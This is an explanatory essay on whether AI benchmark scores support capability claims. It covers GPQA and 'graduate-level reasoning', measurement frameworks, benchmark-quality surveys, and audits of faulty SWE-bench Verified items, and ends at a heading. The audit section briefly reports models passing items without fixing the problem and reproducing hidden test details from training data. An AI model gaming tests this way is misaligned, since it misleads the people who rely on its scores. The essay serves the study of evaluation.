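GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. AI developers often present GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning." Reuel's *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* discusses the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic reported a score of 87% under that label, or about 390 correct answers. The four steps show how much more argument is needed before that score supports a claim about graduate-level reasoning.

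The first step is to say what the label means. Salaudeen and colleagues separate three claims people make based on GPQA. The narrowest is that AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. A wider one drops the multiple-choice format and extends to specialized scientific fields in general. The widest is that the systems have general reasoning abilities that can transfer beyond the specialties people work in. Someone who reads "graduate-level reasoning" in a launch table will probably think of something close to the widest claim, so this section takes that as the intended conclusion.

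The second step is to list the conditions. The model must not have trained on the questions, and the questions must be a fair sample of their kind. Its performance must hold up on other science tests, including ones that aren't multiple-choice. Answering such questions must also capture the essentials of reasoning. Since nobody can observe reasoning directly, Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow two more conditions from Kane. There must be a plausible theory of what reasoning is and how it relates to other properties, and the test must sample the kinds of performance that the theory connects with reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl called a map of such relations a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues think AI research badly needs one and doesn't have it.

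The argument then needs evidence. Sampling error is the smallest worry, since the 95% interval around 87% is only about 3 points either way. Salaudeen and colleagues review the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. Experts wrote the questions and did better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialized knowledge. But the selection of questions may leave out important topics. The GPQA paper also didn't compare results with those on other multiple-choice science tests, real graduate exams or other tests of reasoning.

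It is especially unclear whether GPQA measures reasoning or knowledge. Its creators tested the questions on people who could use Google, to exclude those that anyone could answer by looking things up. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the time limit may have made the questions harder for people in ways unrelated to reasoning. A language model trained on much of the scientific literature may also recall a fact that a non-expert with a search engine would never find, so a "Google-proof" question can still test the model's memory.

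The fourth step is to narrow the conclusion. If the model hadn't seen the questions, we can reasonably conclude that it can answer around 87% of similar multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Extending this to open questions or other sciences would take new evidence, such as a correlation with graduate exam results. GPQA alone provides hardly any support for the claim about general reasoning. Reuel takes much the same view, because the benchmark covers only three fields and doesn't necessarily test any form of reasoning.

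The easiest way to repair such an argument is often to replace the ability with something measurable. Researchers could check the claim "Models with higher GPQA scores do better on PhD qualifying exams" by giving both tests to many models, without first defining reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues call the measurable target a criterion and an ability like reasoning a construct. The claim is harder to support when the criterion is less similar to the benchmark. To infer accurate medical diagnosis from GPQA scores without testing diagnosis directly, you would have to show that scientific and medical reasoning share the relevant skills. Reuel mentions users who might wonder whether a high score means that a model can write their research paper or help with their high school homework. Both could find out without an argument about reasoning by trying the model on a few examples of the work they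 want done.

### Four levels at which to revise

GPQA's makers could try to improve it by writing more questions, or they could first decide what they mean by reasoning. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates these jobs with a four-level framework adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that ties the term to something observable. The instrument is the set of procedures that turn the definition into numbers, such as questions, scoring rules and instructions for human annotators. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

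Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. To systematize it, evaluators might choose three groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and look for particular patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They could then define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. To build the instrument, they must decide who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists may be better at recognizing them, members of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest. Then they write instructions, train the annotators and run pilot studies. To obtain measurements, they apply the instrument to a sample of a chatbot's replies.

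Evaluators may have to revise any of the four:

- **The background concept** changes when people's understanding of a term changes. If a once-neutral word for a group becomes an insult, an old definition may no longer cover what people mean by demeaning text.
- **The systematized concept** may leave something out. Wallach and colleagues imagine members of the chosen groups pointing out that the list of patterns has no slurs, or that it omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational."
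- **The instrument** may not match the definition. A software bug could leave one of the patterns out of the total, for example.
- **The measurements** may come from the wrong sample. If the evaluators took replies only from English conversations and the company then launches the chatbot in Spanish, they will at least need new data.

The 25 wrong answers in the mathematics benchmark's answer key are faults in the instrument, and correcting them also changes the measurements. Deciding that mathematical ability should include writing proofs would change the systematized concept. A lower score after that change wouldn't show that the model had become worse at mathematics or that the old answer key was wrong.

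It can be hard to tell which level is at fault. Wallach and colleagues suggest comparing the annotators' counts with those of a classifier, a program trained to find the same patterns. Both use the same definition, so a disagreement suggests a problem in one of the instruments. If two measures use different definitions, a disagreement could come from the definitions, the instruments or both.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes validity problems as slippage between the levels. A common mistake is to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues think this happened with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping that rely on crowdworkers. Both benchmarks had only broad definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves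 whether a factually true generalization about a group counted as one. When workers disagree about this, there is no agreed definition to settle who is right.

The same term can also need different definitions for different users. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) point out that a software engineer might want to know how accurately a model does the mathematics in one application, while a cognitive scientist might want to compare its mathematical abilities with human cognition. But *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) repeats an old lesson from psychological testing, that even a well-founded concept doesn't automatically produce a working test.

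### Should a theory come first?

Jo and Wilson make a stricter demand. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026), they argue that evaluators should begin with an explicit theory of what it means to be capable at a task. In their view, evaluators already rely on such a theory whenever they treat a score as evidence of capability. The usual practice of averaging the results over all items corresponds to classical test theory, which goes back to the early twentieth century and assumes that

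φ = θ + ε

where φ is the observed score, θ is the true score, and ε is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to θ. This is a fairly reasonable assumption about people, who make careless slips. Language models also make systematic errors, for instance when somebody rewords a question without changing its meaning. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for the effect of the wording:

φ = θ + s(x) + ε

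Here x is the wording of a question and s(x) is how much that wording raises or lowers the score. A benchmark usually has only one wording of each question, and the same people tend to write them all, so the wording effects may not cancel out. If a model scores 80% on the published wording and averages 70% over ten rewordings, evaluators have to decide which score they mean by its capability.

To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source language models on eight sets of short tasks, with several wordings of each question, and analyzed the same answers under four theories. One model was equally accurate at a word-category task and at detecting sarcasm. Under a theory that accounts for difficulty, its estimated ability was higher on the word-category task because those questions were harder. Two other theories divided performance into skills. Under the first,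 bad movie recommendations could only mean that a model was weak at social reasoning. The second also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, so it produced much higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. The choice of theory made the most difference to conclusions about particular skills like this one. Still, most of the skill estimates were similar under both theories, and simple averages generally ranked the models in the same order as the theory that accounts for difficulty.

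Jo and Wilson want evaluators to fill in a card that states what a higher score means, which skills the questions require and which kinds of variation count as noise. They don't claim that one theory is correct, and they want evaluators to check whether the conclusions hold up under other theories. They also discuss the objections that benchmarks are engineering tools that should be quick and simple, and that benchmarks should above all predict real-world results. They reply that both uses are legitimate but still involve assumptions, which people are likely to forget when they use the scores for something else.

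Useful measurement probably doesn't always require a good theory first, since people made useful thermometers long before they understood heat. A company whose records show that one test score has predicted customer complaints for years can reasonably keep using that score without a theory of capability. But those records cover only past models. If developers change how they train models, the company will want some idea of why the score predicted complaints before relying on it again.

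Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, is more worried about the theories that benchmarks already contain. A benchmark that rewards answers for matching a key in effect defines a capability as producing matching answers. People then assume that success on the benchmark shows the capability in general, and developers build systems to do well on it. Over time, researchers may come to understand the capability as whatever these systems do. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from contamination and from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. In Goodhart's law, the real target is assumed to stay fixed while the measure drifts away from it, whereas in the process Kalaitzidis describes, people's idea of the target changes too.

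Kalaitzidis's main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that learn autonomously from the world. They suggested comparing how many attempts such a system and a person need to learn a new task, and counting how many hours of speech the system needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system that learns from live feedback and one that relies on earlier training could get the same results. He would interrupt the feedback to see whether learning suffers. He thinks a benchmark fails if a system can pass it without the mechanism that the claimed capability requires, or if the benchmark can't single out a system that has that mechanism.

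This is a demanding standard, since clever shortcuts or a large enough memory could pass most tests of behavior. It also seems unnecessary if the claim is only about behavior. A passenger who wants to know whether a translation program will get her through a train journey doesn't need to know how it works. The mechanism matters more when people expect good behavior to continue in new conditions. A model that refuses dangerous requests because it recognizes the danger may keep refusing when the wording changes, while one that has learned the phrases in a safety benchmark may not. Kalaitzidis accepts that his procedure works only for claims about mechanisms and yields candidate tests that still need validation. He says people should reject the procedure if ordinary benchmarks predict behavior in new conditions at least as well.

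### Can an argument support too much?

The form M(F) ∧ A → I makes it easy to argue for almost anything. To conclude that a model reasons at graduate level, you only have to assume that GPQA scores reflect graduate-level reasoning. The strength of the argument then depends mostly on the third step, and on whether the people who gather the evidence are willing to look for problems. An argument can be weak even when each of its assumptions looks safe. If a conclusion rests on four independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%. The conclusion might still be true if one of them failed, but people would need another reason to believe it.

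A developer can also abuse the fourth step by defending only the narrow claim about multiple-choice questions when critics object, while leaving "graduate-level reasoning" in the launch table. Branford and Kraft complain that benchmarks turn limited technical performance into public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety." Kane's account doesn't justify this, because the label is itself an interpretation that needs support. Applying the four steps to the words the developer publishes would guard against this.

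An assumption that everybody shares is harder to guard against. If all the reasoning benchmarks consist of questions with one known answer, models that do well on one will probably do well on the others, which looks like good evidence for extrapolation. Researchers who have come to think of reasoning as answering such questions will also accept the conceptualization. The argument will satisfy everyone who checks it and may still be wrong, so argument-based validity can support a false conclusion, at least for a while. If the conclusion is false, then on the correspondence account the test was invalid all along. That account doesn't give researchers a way to find this out, but it does give them something to investigate, which is what causes the scores. They can change details of a question that shouldn't matter to a system that reasons, and see whether the answers change.

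People who rely on a score often can't check the argument themselves, because they didn't make the benchmark and can't search a developer's training data for its questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore want benchmark makers to stay in close contact with users and explain their design choices. Wallach and colleagues want every set of measurements to come with a clear description of the definition, the instrument and the checks on validity, and want users to check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

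## Surveys of benchmark quality and the dispute over adequacy

People who rely on a benchmark often know little about it beyond what its makers have published. Several groups of researchers have therefore reviewed large numbers of these publications to see how often benchmark makers define what they measure, test their results statistically, or argue that their tests are valid. The findings are mostly discouraging, but researchers who accept them still disagree about what would make a benchmark good enough.

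### A review of 445 papers

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out papers that didn't fit, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then checked those 522 by hand and kept 445.

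An expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. The questions covered the phenomenon the benchmark is supposed to measure (its construct), the task, the scoring and the authors' claims. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the scoring checks for an exact match with the key. These were some of the results:

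| What the papers did | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

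The reviewers regarded 47.8% of the definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as harmlessness, has many definitions or no clear one. So about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition, 37% gave a contested one and 22% gave none.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. The makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their items from whatever datasets were easy to get. For these benchmarks, the standard error is therefore a poor guide to how far the score is from performance on the wider range of tasks.

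The review is itself a measurement, and Bean and colleagues checked its reliability by having reviewers assess 46 of the papers twice. They report agreement as a kappa, which corrects for the matches that guessing would produce. In the version they used,

κ = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where a is the share of cases in which two reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers. The average kappa was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing 76% of the time, when coin flips would agree 50% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than their decimals suggest. Still, it would take a lot of misreading to turn 16% into a majority.

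Based on the results, Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the phenomenon, including what it leaves out.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for example by checking whether models lose points over the answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of any dataset you reuse.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some items secret.
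6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyze the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K. The benchmark's makers gave a reasonably clear definition and wrote new problems, but they did no error analysis. They also knew that a model could reason correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have made the calculator part of the benchmark, because otherwise two laboratories can get different scores just by making different choices about calculators. They judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school math, but want more clarity when people use the results to make claims about logical reasoning.

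### Scoring benchmarks and collecting complaints

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) looked at fewer benchmarks in more detail. The team drew up 46 good practices from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, then scored 24 benchmarks on each. A benchmark got 15 points for fully following a practice, 10 for partly following it, 5 if its makers mentioned the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. At least two team members scored each benchmark independently and then agreed on a final score. They consider an average score of 10 or more reasonably good.

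MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, scored lowest, at 5.5. GPQA, the science benchmark behind many claims of "graduate-level reasoning", scored 11.0. Anthropic had reported results on both when launching Claude 3, without mentioning the difference in quality. Across all 24 benchmarks, the average score was 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes criteria such as working code and available data. For 17 benchmarks, the makers provided no easy way to rerun the original results, and for another four they provided only part of what was needed. For 14, they neither tested the same model several times nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty.

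*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss problems with benchmarks. The researchers, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, started with well-cited critiques and found more by following their references and later citations. They sort the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak validity, commercial pressure, gaming and risks that nobody has thought to test for.

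One of their examples is a program that appeared good at spotting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Doctors had already treated many of the patients with a chest drain, and the program had learned to recognize the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

Readers can learn from a collection of critiques how benchmarks fail, but they can't estimate how often. Eriksson and colleagues generally left out papers that introduce new benchmarks, and people rarely write critiques of benchmarks that work well. They conclude that benchmarks, used alone or as the main evidence, are currently unfit to provide the safety assurances that policymakers want. That conclusion doesn't depend on how often benchmarks fail.

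### What developers choose to advertise

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that reach the public, to which conference papers are an incomplete guide. It covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. The announcements featured 231 benchmarks, but 146 of these (63.2%) were used by only one developer, so readers often couldn't compare models from different companies. Even the most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

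Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers present it as a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it put it under coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". If validity depends on the conclusion someone draws from a score, each new label needs its own supporting argument, even though the test items are the same.

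GPQA is a similar case. According to Baack and colleagues, its makers wanted hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they can't easily check. GPQA Diamond, its hardest subset, was Western developers' most favored benchmark in 2025, and 90% of the subset's questions are in chemistry and physics.

Criticism also didn't seem to deter developers from using a benchmark. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, came after an outside review had found that many of its chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. Developers had also fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models.

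None of the 231 benchmarks that companies presented to the general public dealt with bias, harm or safety. Developers may still have run such tests, since they usually report them in model cards, more technical documents that Baack and colleagues excluded. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, lists a bias benchmark called BBQ among those used for the release of GPT-5 in August 2025.

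### What missing documentation proves

Bean and colleagues found that 46.6% of the papers gave no evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, but some of those benchmarks may still measure it. Similarly, a thermometer whose maker publishes nothing about its calibration may be just as accurate as one with a full published account, though a buyer has less reason to trust it.

Some omissions are also easier for readers to repair than others. If each item is marked right or wrong, a reader can estimate an unreported standard error from the score and the number of items. A missing definition is much harder to supply. When two benchmark papers use the word "reasoning" without defining it, readers can't tell from the papers whether it means the same thing in both.

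Good documentation doesn't prove that a benchmark is a good measure either. Benchmark makers can explain in detail how they chose and checked their questions and still publish a faulty answer key. Reuel and colleagues used only information from the makers, which is appropriate for judging documentation but means that their assessment doesn't count errors discovered by outsiders.

Researchers need to look at a benchmark's items or scores to find out whether it measures what its makers intended. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* takes up an old idea from psychological testing, that a test's scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar things and not with scores on tests of different things. If two reasoning benchmarks correlated no more strongly with each other than with a test of factual recall, there would be little evidence that they measure reasoning in particular, however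 carefully their makers had defined it.

Averages over many papers can also mislead, because they give a benchmark that nobody uses the same weight as one that appears in dozens of announcements. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that by focusing on conferences they may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Such an omission could matter a good deal, since Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the advertised benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia.

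### Is a checklist enough?

A checklist of good practice is the easiest standard to apply, because outsiders can verify most items without first agreeing on what reasoning or harmlessness is. Many improvements also take little work, such as naming a contact person or adding comments to the code. Reuel and colleagues admit that someone could game their scoring by meeting only the easy criteria, but point out that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none.

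A benchmark can do well on the checklist and still not support the conclusions people draw from it. GPQA scores 11.0, above the threshold for "reasonably good", yet its questions provide hardly any support for claims about general reasoning. The scoring gives every criterion equal weight, so explaining the code counts as much as defining the tested ability. Reuel and colleagues offer the checklist only as minimum quality assurance and leave judgments of construct validity to experts in each field.

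Bean and colleagues include construct validity in their checklist, but a benchmark maker can check off that item with a weak argument. They suggest that benchmark makers publish their answers and explain every item they skipped. This is more useful than a total score because readers can disagree with the reasons.

### Can any finite test measure general ability?

Raji and colleagues think that better practice can't fix some benchmarks. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After walking through several rooms, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. They argue that a dataset can no more represent vision or language understanding in general than the museum can contain the world, and that expanding the dataset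 wouldn't help.

They support this by looking at how researchers chose the contents of two influential benchmarks. For GLUE, a test of general language understanding, the makers informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down mainly by practical considerations, such as licensing and whether the task was still hard enough for current systems. The resulting benchmark contained only English text and did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires. ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, took its categories from an existing dictionary-like database. In one version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Researchers found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures for words like "wedding" and "spice".

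A finite test can still support conclusions about a much larger group if we can define that group and sample from it at random. A poll of 1,000 voters can give a good estimate of the opinions of millions, and a few hundred arithmetic problems can do the same for a model's accuracy on a much larger set. But for "language understanding", nobody has a list of all the relevant tasks or knows how much weight each should get. Raji and colleagues' argument is therefore strong against benchmarks that claim to cover an undefined range, but weaker against a broad benchmark whose makers define the range and sample from it.

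Raji and colleagues recommend alternatives that include audits, error analysis and sets of items that systematically probe specific weaknesses. These are also finite, but they are meant to show where a system fails, which requires much less of the sample than an average that is supposed to represent everything. Raji and colleagues accept that a suite like GLUE can show whether a model performs well across the tasks it contains, but they object to calling this general understanding.

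### Narrow tests and borrowed exams

One way to avoid overly broad claims is to build narrower benchmarks. Saxon and colleagues, in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), argue for tests of specific capabilities that predict how a system will perform in actual use. Raji and colleagues likewise want benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context. Such tests are easier to check because their results can be compared with performance on the job. Eriksson and colleagues point to an unmet need for them in medicine, describing research that compared the tasks for which medical staff wanted AI help with the available clinical datasets. It found no benchmarks for the tasks in greatest demand.

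But a narrow test can still measure the wrong thing. Detecting collapsed lungs is a specific, practical task, yet the program learned to find chest drains instead. Developers of general-purpose chatbots also can't build a separate test for every use, because customers keep finding new ones. They need some broader evidence to decide which uses are worth testing, even if that evidence is too weak to justify any particular use.

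A related dispute is about whether to test AI with exams designed for people, such as bar exams and medical licensing tests. Eriksson and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who remark that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." The case against using these exams for AI is that their validity depends on facts about human candidates. Someone who can answer questions about contract law has usually also learned to read a document carefully and knows roughly how a client would describe a problem, so examiners needn't test those skills separately. A language model might have memorized thousands of similar questions without learning those skills.

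Exam writers also leave out things that people find easy or that would only waste their time. Candidates take AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these problems wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Exams normally don't ask the same question in several wordings either, since that would be pointless for a person, though it can matter for a language model.

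This is a good reason not to treat evidence that an exam works for people as evidence that it works for models, but researchers can still use the questions. They can reword them, change the numbers, and check whether models with higher exam scores also do better at legal or medical work. If so, the exam is a useful predictor for those models, whether or not the models answer the questions the way people do. Someone who only wants to know whether a model can solve AIME problems can use AIME as it is.

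### Guiding a builder and certifying a system

Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory that studies AI measurement, thinks the two sides are often arguing about different things. In *Compass and certificate*, he imagines a policy researcher who complains that benchmarks reveal almost nothing about whether a system is fit for use, and a machine-learning researcher who replies that the field would be lost without them. He thinks both are right, because the first is talking about certifying a system and the second about guiding the people who build it.

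Evaluators of educational programs have long made a similar distinction. In 1967 Michael Scriven called evaluation formative if it aims to improve something during development, and summative if it judges the finished product. A correct ranking is often enough for formative evaluation, such as a team's choice between two training methods, but a hospital doing summative evaluation to decide whether to let a model answer patients' questions needs more than a ranking.

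Koyejo cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with people who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. They all used benchmarks to compare models. Those in academia considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, but those in product development and policy often judged them inadequate for important decisions. The benchmarks judged inadequate included ones that a company had built for its own task, which is further evidence that a narrow test isn't automatically adequate.

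Mistakes in the two kinds of evaluation also tend to harm different people. A developer who misreads a benchmark and wastes a training run bears the loss, but if a company releases an unsafe system because it passed a test, the harm may fall on users, who had no say in the choice of test. Developers can run a small trial before they commit themselves. Koyejo thinks regulators have less room to do this, and they face companies that will optimize for whatever test the rules contain, so they need stronger evidence than developers do.

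The distinction settles part of the dispute over adequacy. Someone who defends MMLU as a rough guide during development doesn't disagree with someone who rejects it as proof that a model is ready for a law firm. Likewise, a checklist may be enough for a benchmark that researchers use to compare early ideas. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that a test can help detect the effect of a change to a model even if it is unsuitable for measuring a broad capability. The paper asks authors to state what a score should mean, which models it applies to, how to run the test and what decision the result should inform.

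But Koyejo goes too far in suggesting that critics like Raji and colleagues are attacking only the certificate. They also argue that benchmarks have guided researchers badly. In the 1960s, they write, the AI community's interest in chess led it to concentrate on methods for searching through possible moves and neglect other problems and approaches. This did not require anyone to mistake a chess program for a certified general intelligence. The benchmark could rank chess programs well and still be a poor guide for people who wanted to build machines that could do other things.

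Koyejo accepts that training aimed at a benchmark can send a whole field in the wrong direction, and that a benchmark's use as a guide has to be justified. He also describes the harm from a bad guide as mostly internal and recoverable. That is plausible for a single developer that loses a few weeks on a training run, but less so for a research community that spends years on one family of methods, because the alternatives may lose their funding and researchers in the meantime.

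## Audits that found errors in the tests

Even good documentation can't rule out faulty items, so from 2024 to 2026 several teams checked the individual items in two prominent benchmarks, SWE-bench for coding and FrontierMath for mathematics. They found far more faulty items in both than people had assumed.

An audit usually has five steps. The auditors choose which items to examine, often those that strong models fail, because even a strong model tends to fail a faulty item. Experts or AI models flag the items that look wrong, and people check by hand for mistaken flags. The benchmark's makers then correct or remove the faulty items. Finally, someone reruns the models to see how the scores change.

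### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Its items come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. People report bugs in posts called issues, and the programmer who fixes a bug usually submits tests along with the new code. Each item gives the model the issue and the code from before the fix. The model writes its own fix, called a patch, without seeing the tests. To pass, the patch must satisfy the tests that the old code failed and not break anything that worked before.

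Programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject other good ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test requires the function to show a warning in the exact words the maintainers chose in a discussion that the model can't see.

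OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the items. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. OpenAI excluded any item that received a single rating of 2 or 3. This removed 68.3% of the items, and OpenAI admits that the screening was probably too strict. It chose 500 of the remaining items for SWE-bench Verified.

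OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Removing hard items would also raise scores, so OpenAI compared items that developers had rated as similarly difficult. Scores rose within these groups too, most clearly among the easier items, which suggests that the screening removed impossible items and not just hard ones.

### Where an honest solver would stop

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 items that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these items had serious faults. In 35.5% of the items, the tests were too narrow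 because they required details of the original fix. In 18.8%, they were too wide because they checked for things that weren't requested in the issue. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to show the types declared for variables. The programmer who added this wrote a helper function named "get_annotation", and the test file loads that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model makes the diagrams work with a differently named helper, the test stops with an error before it checks any diagram. A wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The item describes only one of them, so models often fix that bug and fail the tests for the other two.

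A share of 59.4% of 138 items is 82 items, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Suppose that these 82 reject all honest work, meaning a correct patch by someone who has only the issue and the code, and that the other 418 are sound. A perfect but honest solver would then score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The top score of 80.9% was only 2.7 points below that. On these assumptions, most of the 19 points the best model missed were unreachable without cheating, so further progress would barely raise scores.

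The assumption that all 82 reject honest work is probably too strong, since a model can guess a hidden detail or work it out from the surrounding code. It can also reproduce the detail from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. If those are among the 82, a model that solved them and all the sound items would score 89.8%. One of the 31 comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its tests require a setting called "edit_only" that isn't explicitly requested in the issue, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some items.

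So a model can score above 83.6%, but it may do so by knowing or guessing what the tests check for. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own tests of models, had earlier described the error rate in SWE-bench Verified as "relatively low", but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

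### The bias from auditing failures

The figure of 82 is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 items. The 59.4% rate also can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose items it had reason to expect were faulty.

An audit of failed items can find tests that are too strict, but it will mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier research in which AI systems could pass 5.3% of the items in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the problem. These items overstated the systems' performance by about 2.3%.

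If auditors repair only one kind of fault, the total score can become less accurate. Suppose a coding benchmark has 500 items, of which 20 have tests that reject every solution and 80 have tests that accept every solution. A model that correctly solves 80% of each kind of item passes 320 of the 400 sound items, none of the 20 and all of the 80. Its score is 400 out of 500, or 80%, which matches its true ability. An audit of failures then finds and repairs the 20 strict tests. The model now passes 16 of those items, so its score rises to 83.2%, which is 3.2 points too high even though every repair was correct.

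In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) examined all 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, not just those that AI systems had failed. Two AI models read each issue and its tests and judged whether the tests would reject a reasonable, correct fix. They counted an item as too strict only if both models flagged it. They first checked the method on items that earlier human reviews or results had marked as too strict or fine. Both models flagged 89% of the strict items and 4% of the fine ones, though all of these items were fairly clear cases. In SWE-bench Verified, both models flagged 117 items, or 23%. The 30 leading systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged items and 88% of the others.

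The AI judges may have just been flagging hard items. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the disputed requirements in the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening a sound test also lets more patches through, so they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong patches that passed because the test was weaker. If all of the 61% were correct, individual scores would rise by up to 12 points and 28 of the 30 systems would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound.

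They looked only for strict tests. They also describe the SWE-ABS project, which wrote harder tests for the same benchmark. Those tests rejected about 20% of the leading systems' previously accepted patches, and all 30 systems changed rank. The two corrections move scores in opposite directions, but adding them together wouldn't be safe because both sets of new tests may contain mistakes.

Auditors can guard against mistaken flags by requiring evidence for each one. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training models. To flag a test as too strict, an AI reviewer had to produce an alternative fix that the test rejected. The two reviewing systems examined and debated each other's examples in 374 cases, mostly ones where they disagreed or were unsure, and cleared 171 of the tasks.

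### SWE-bench Pro and its retraction

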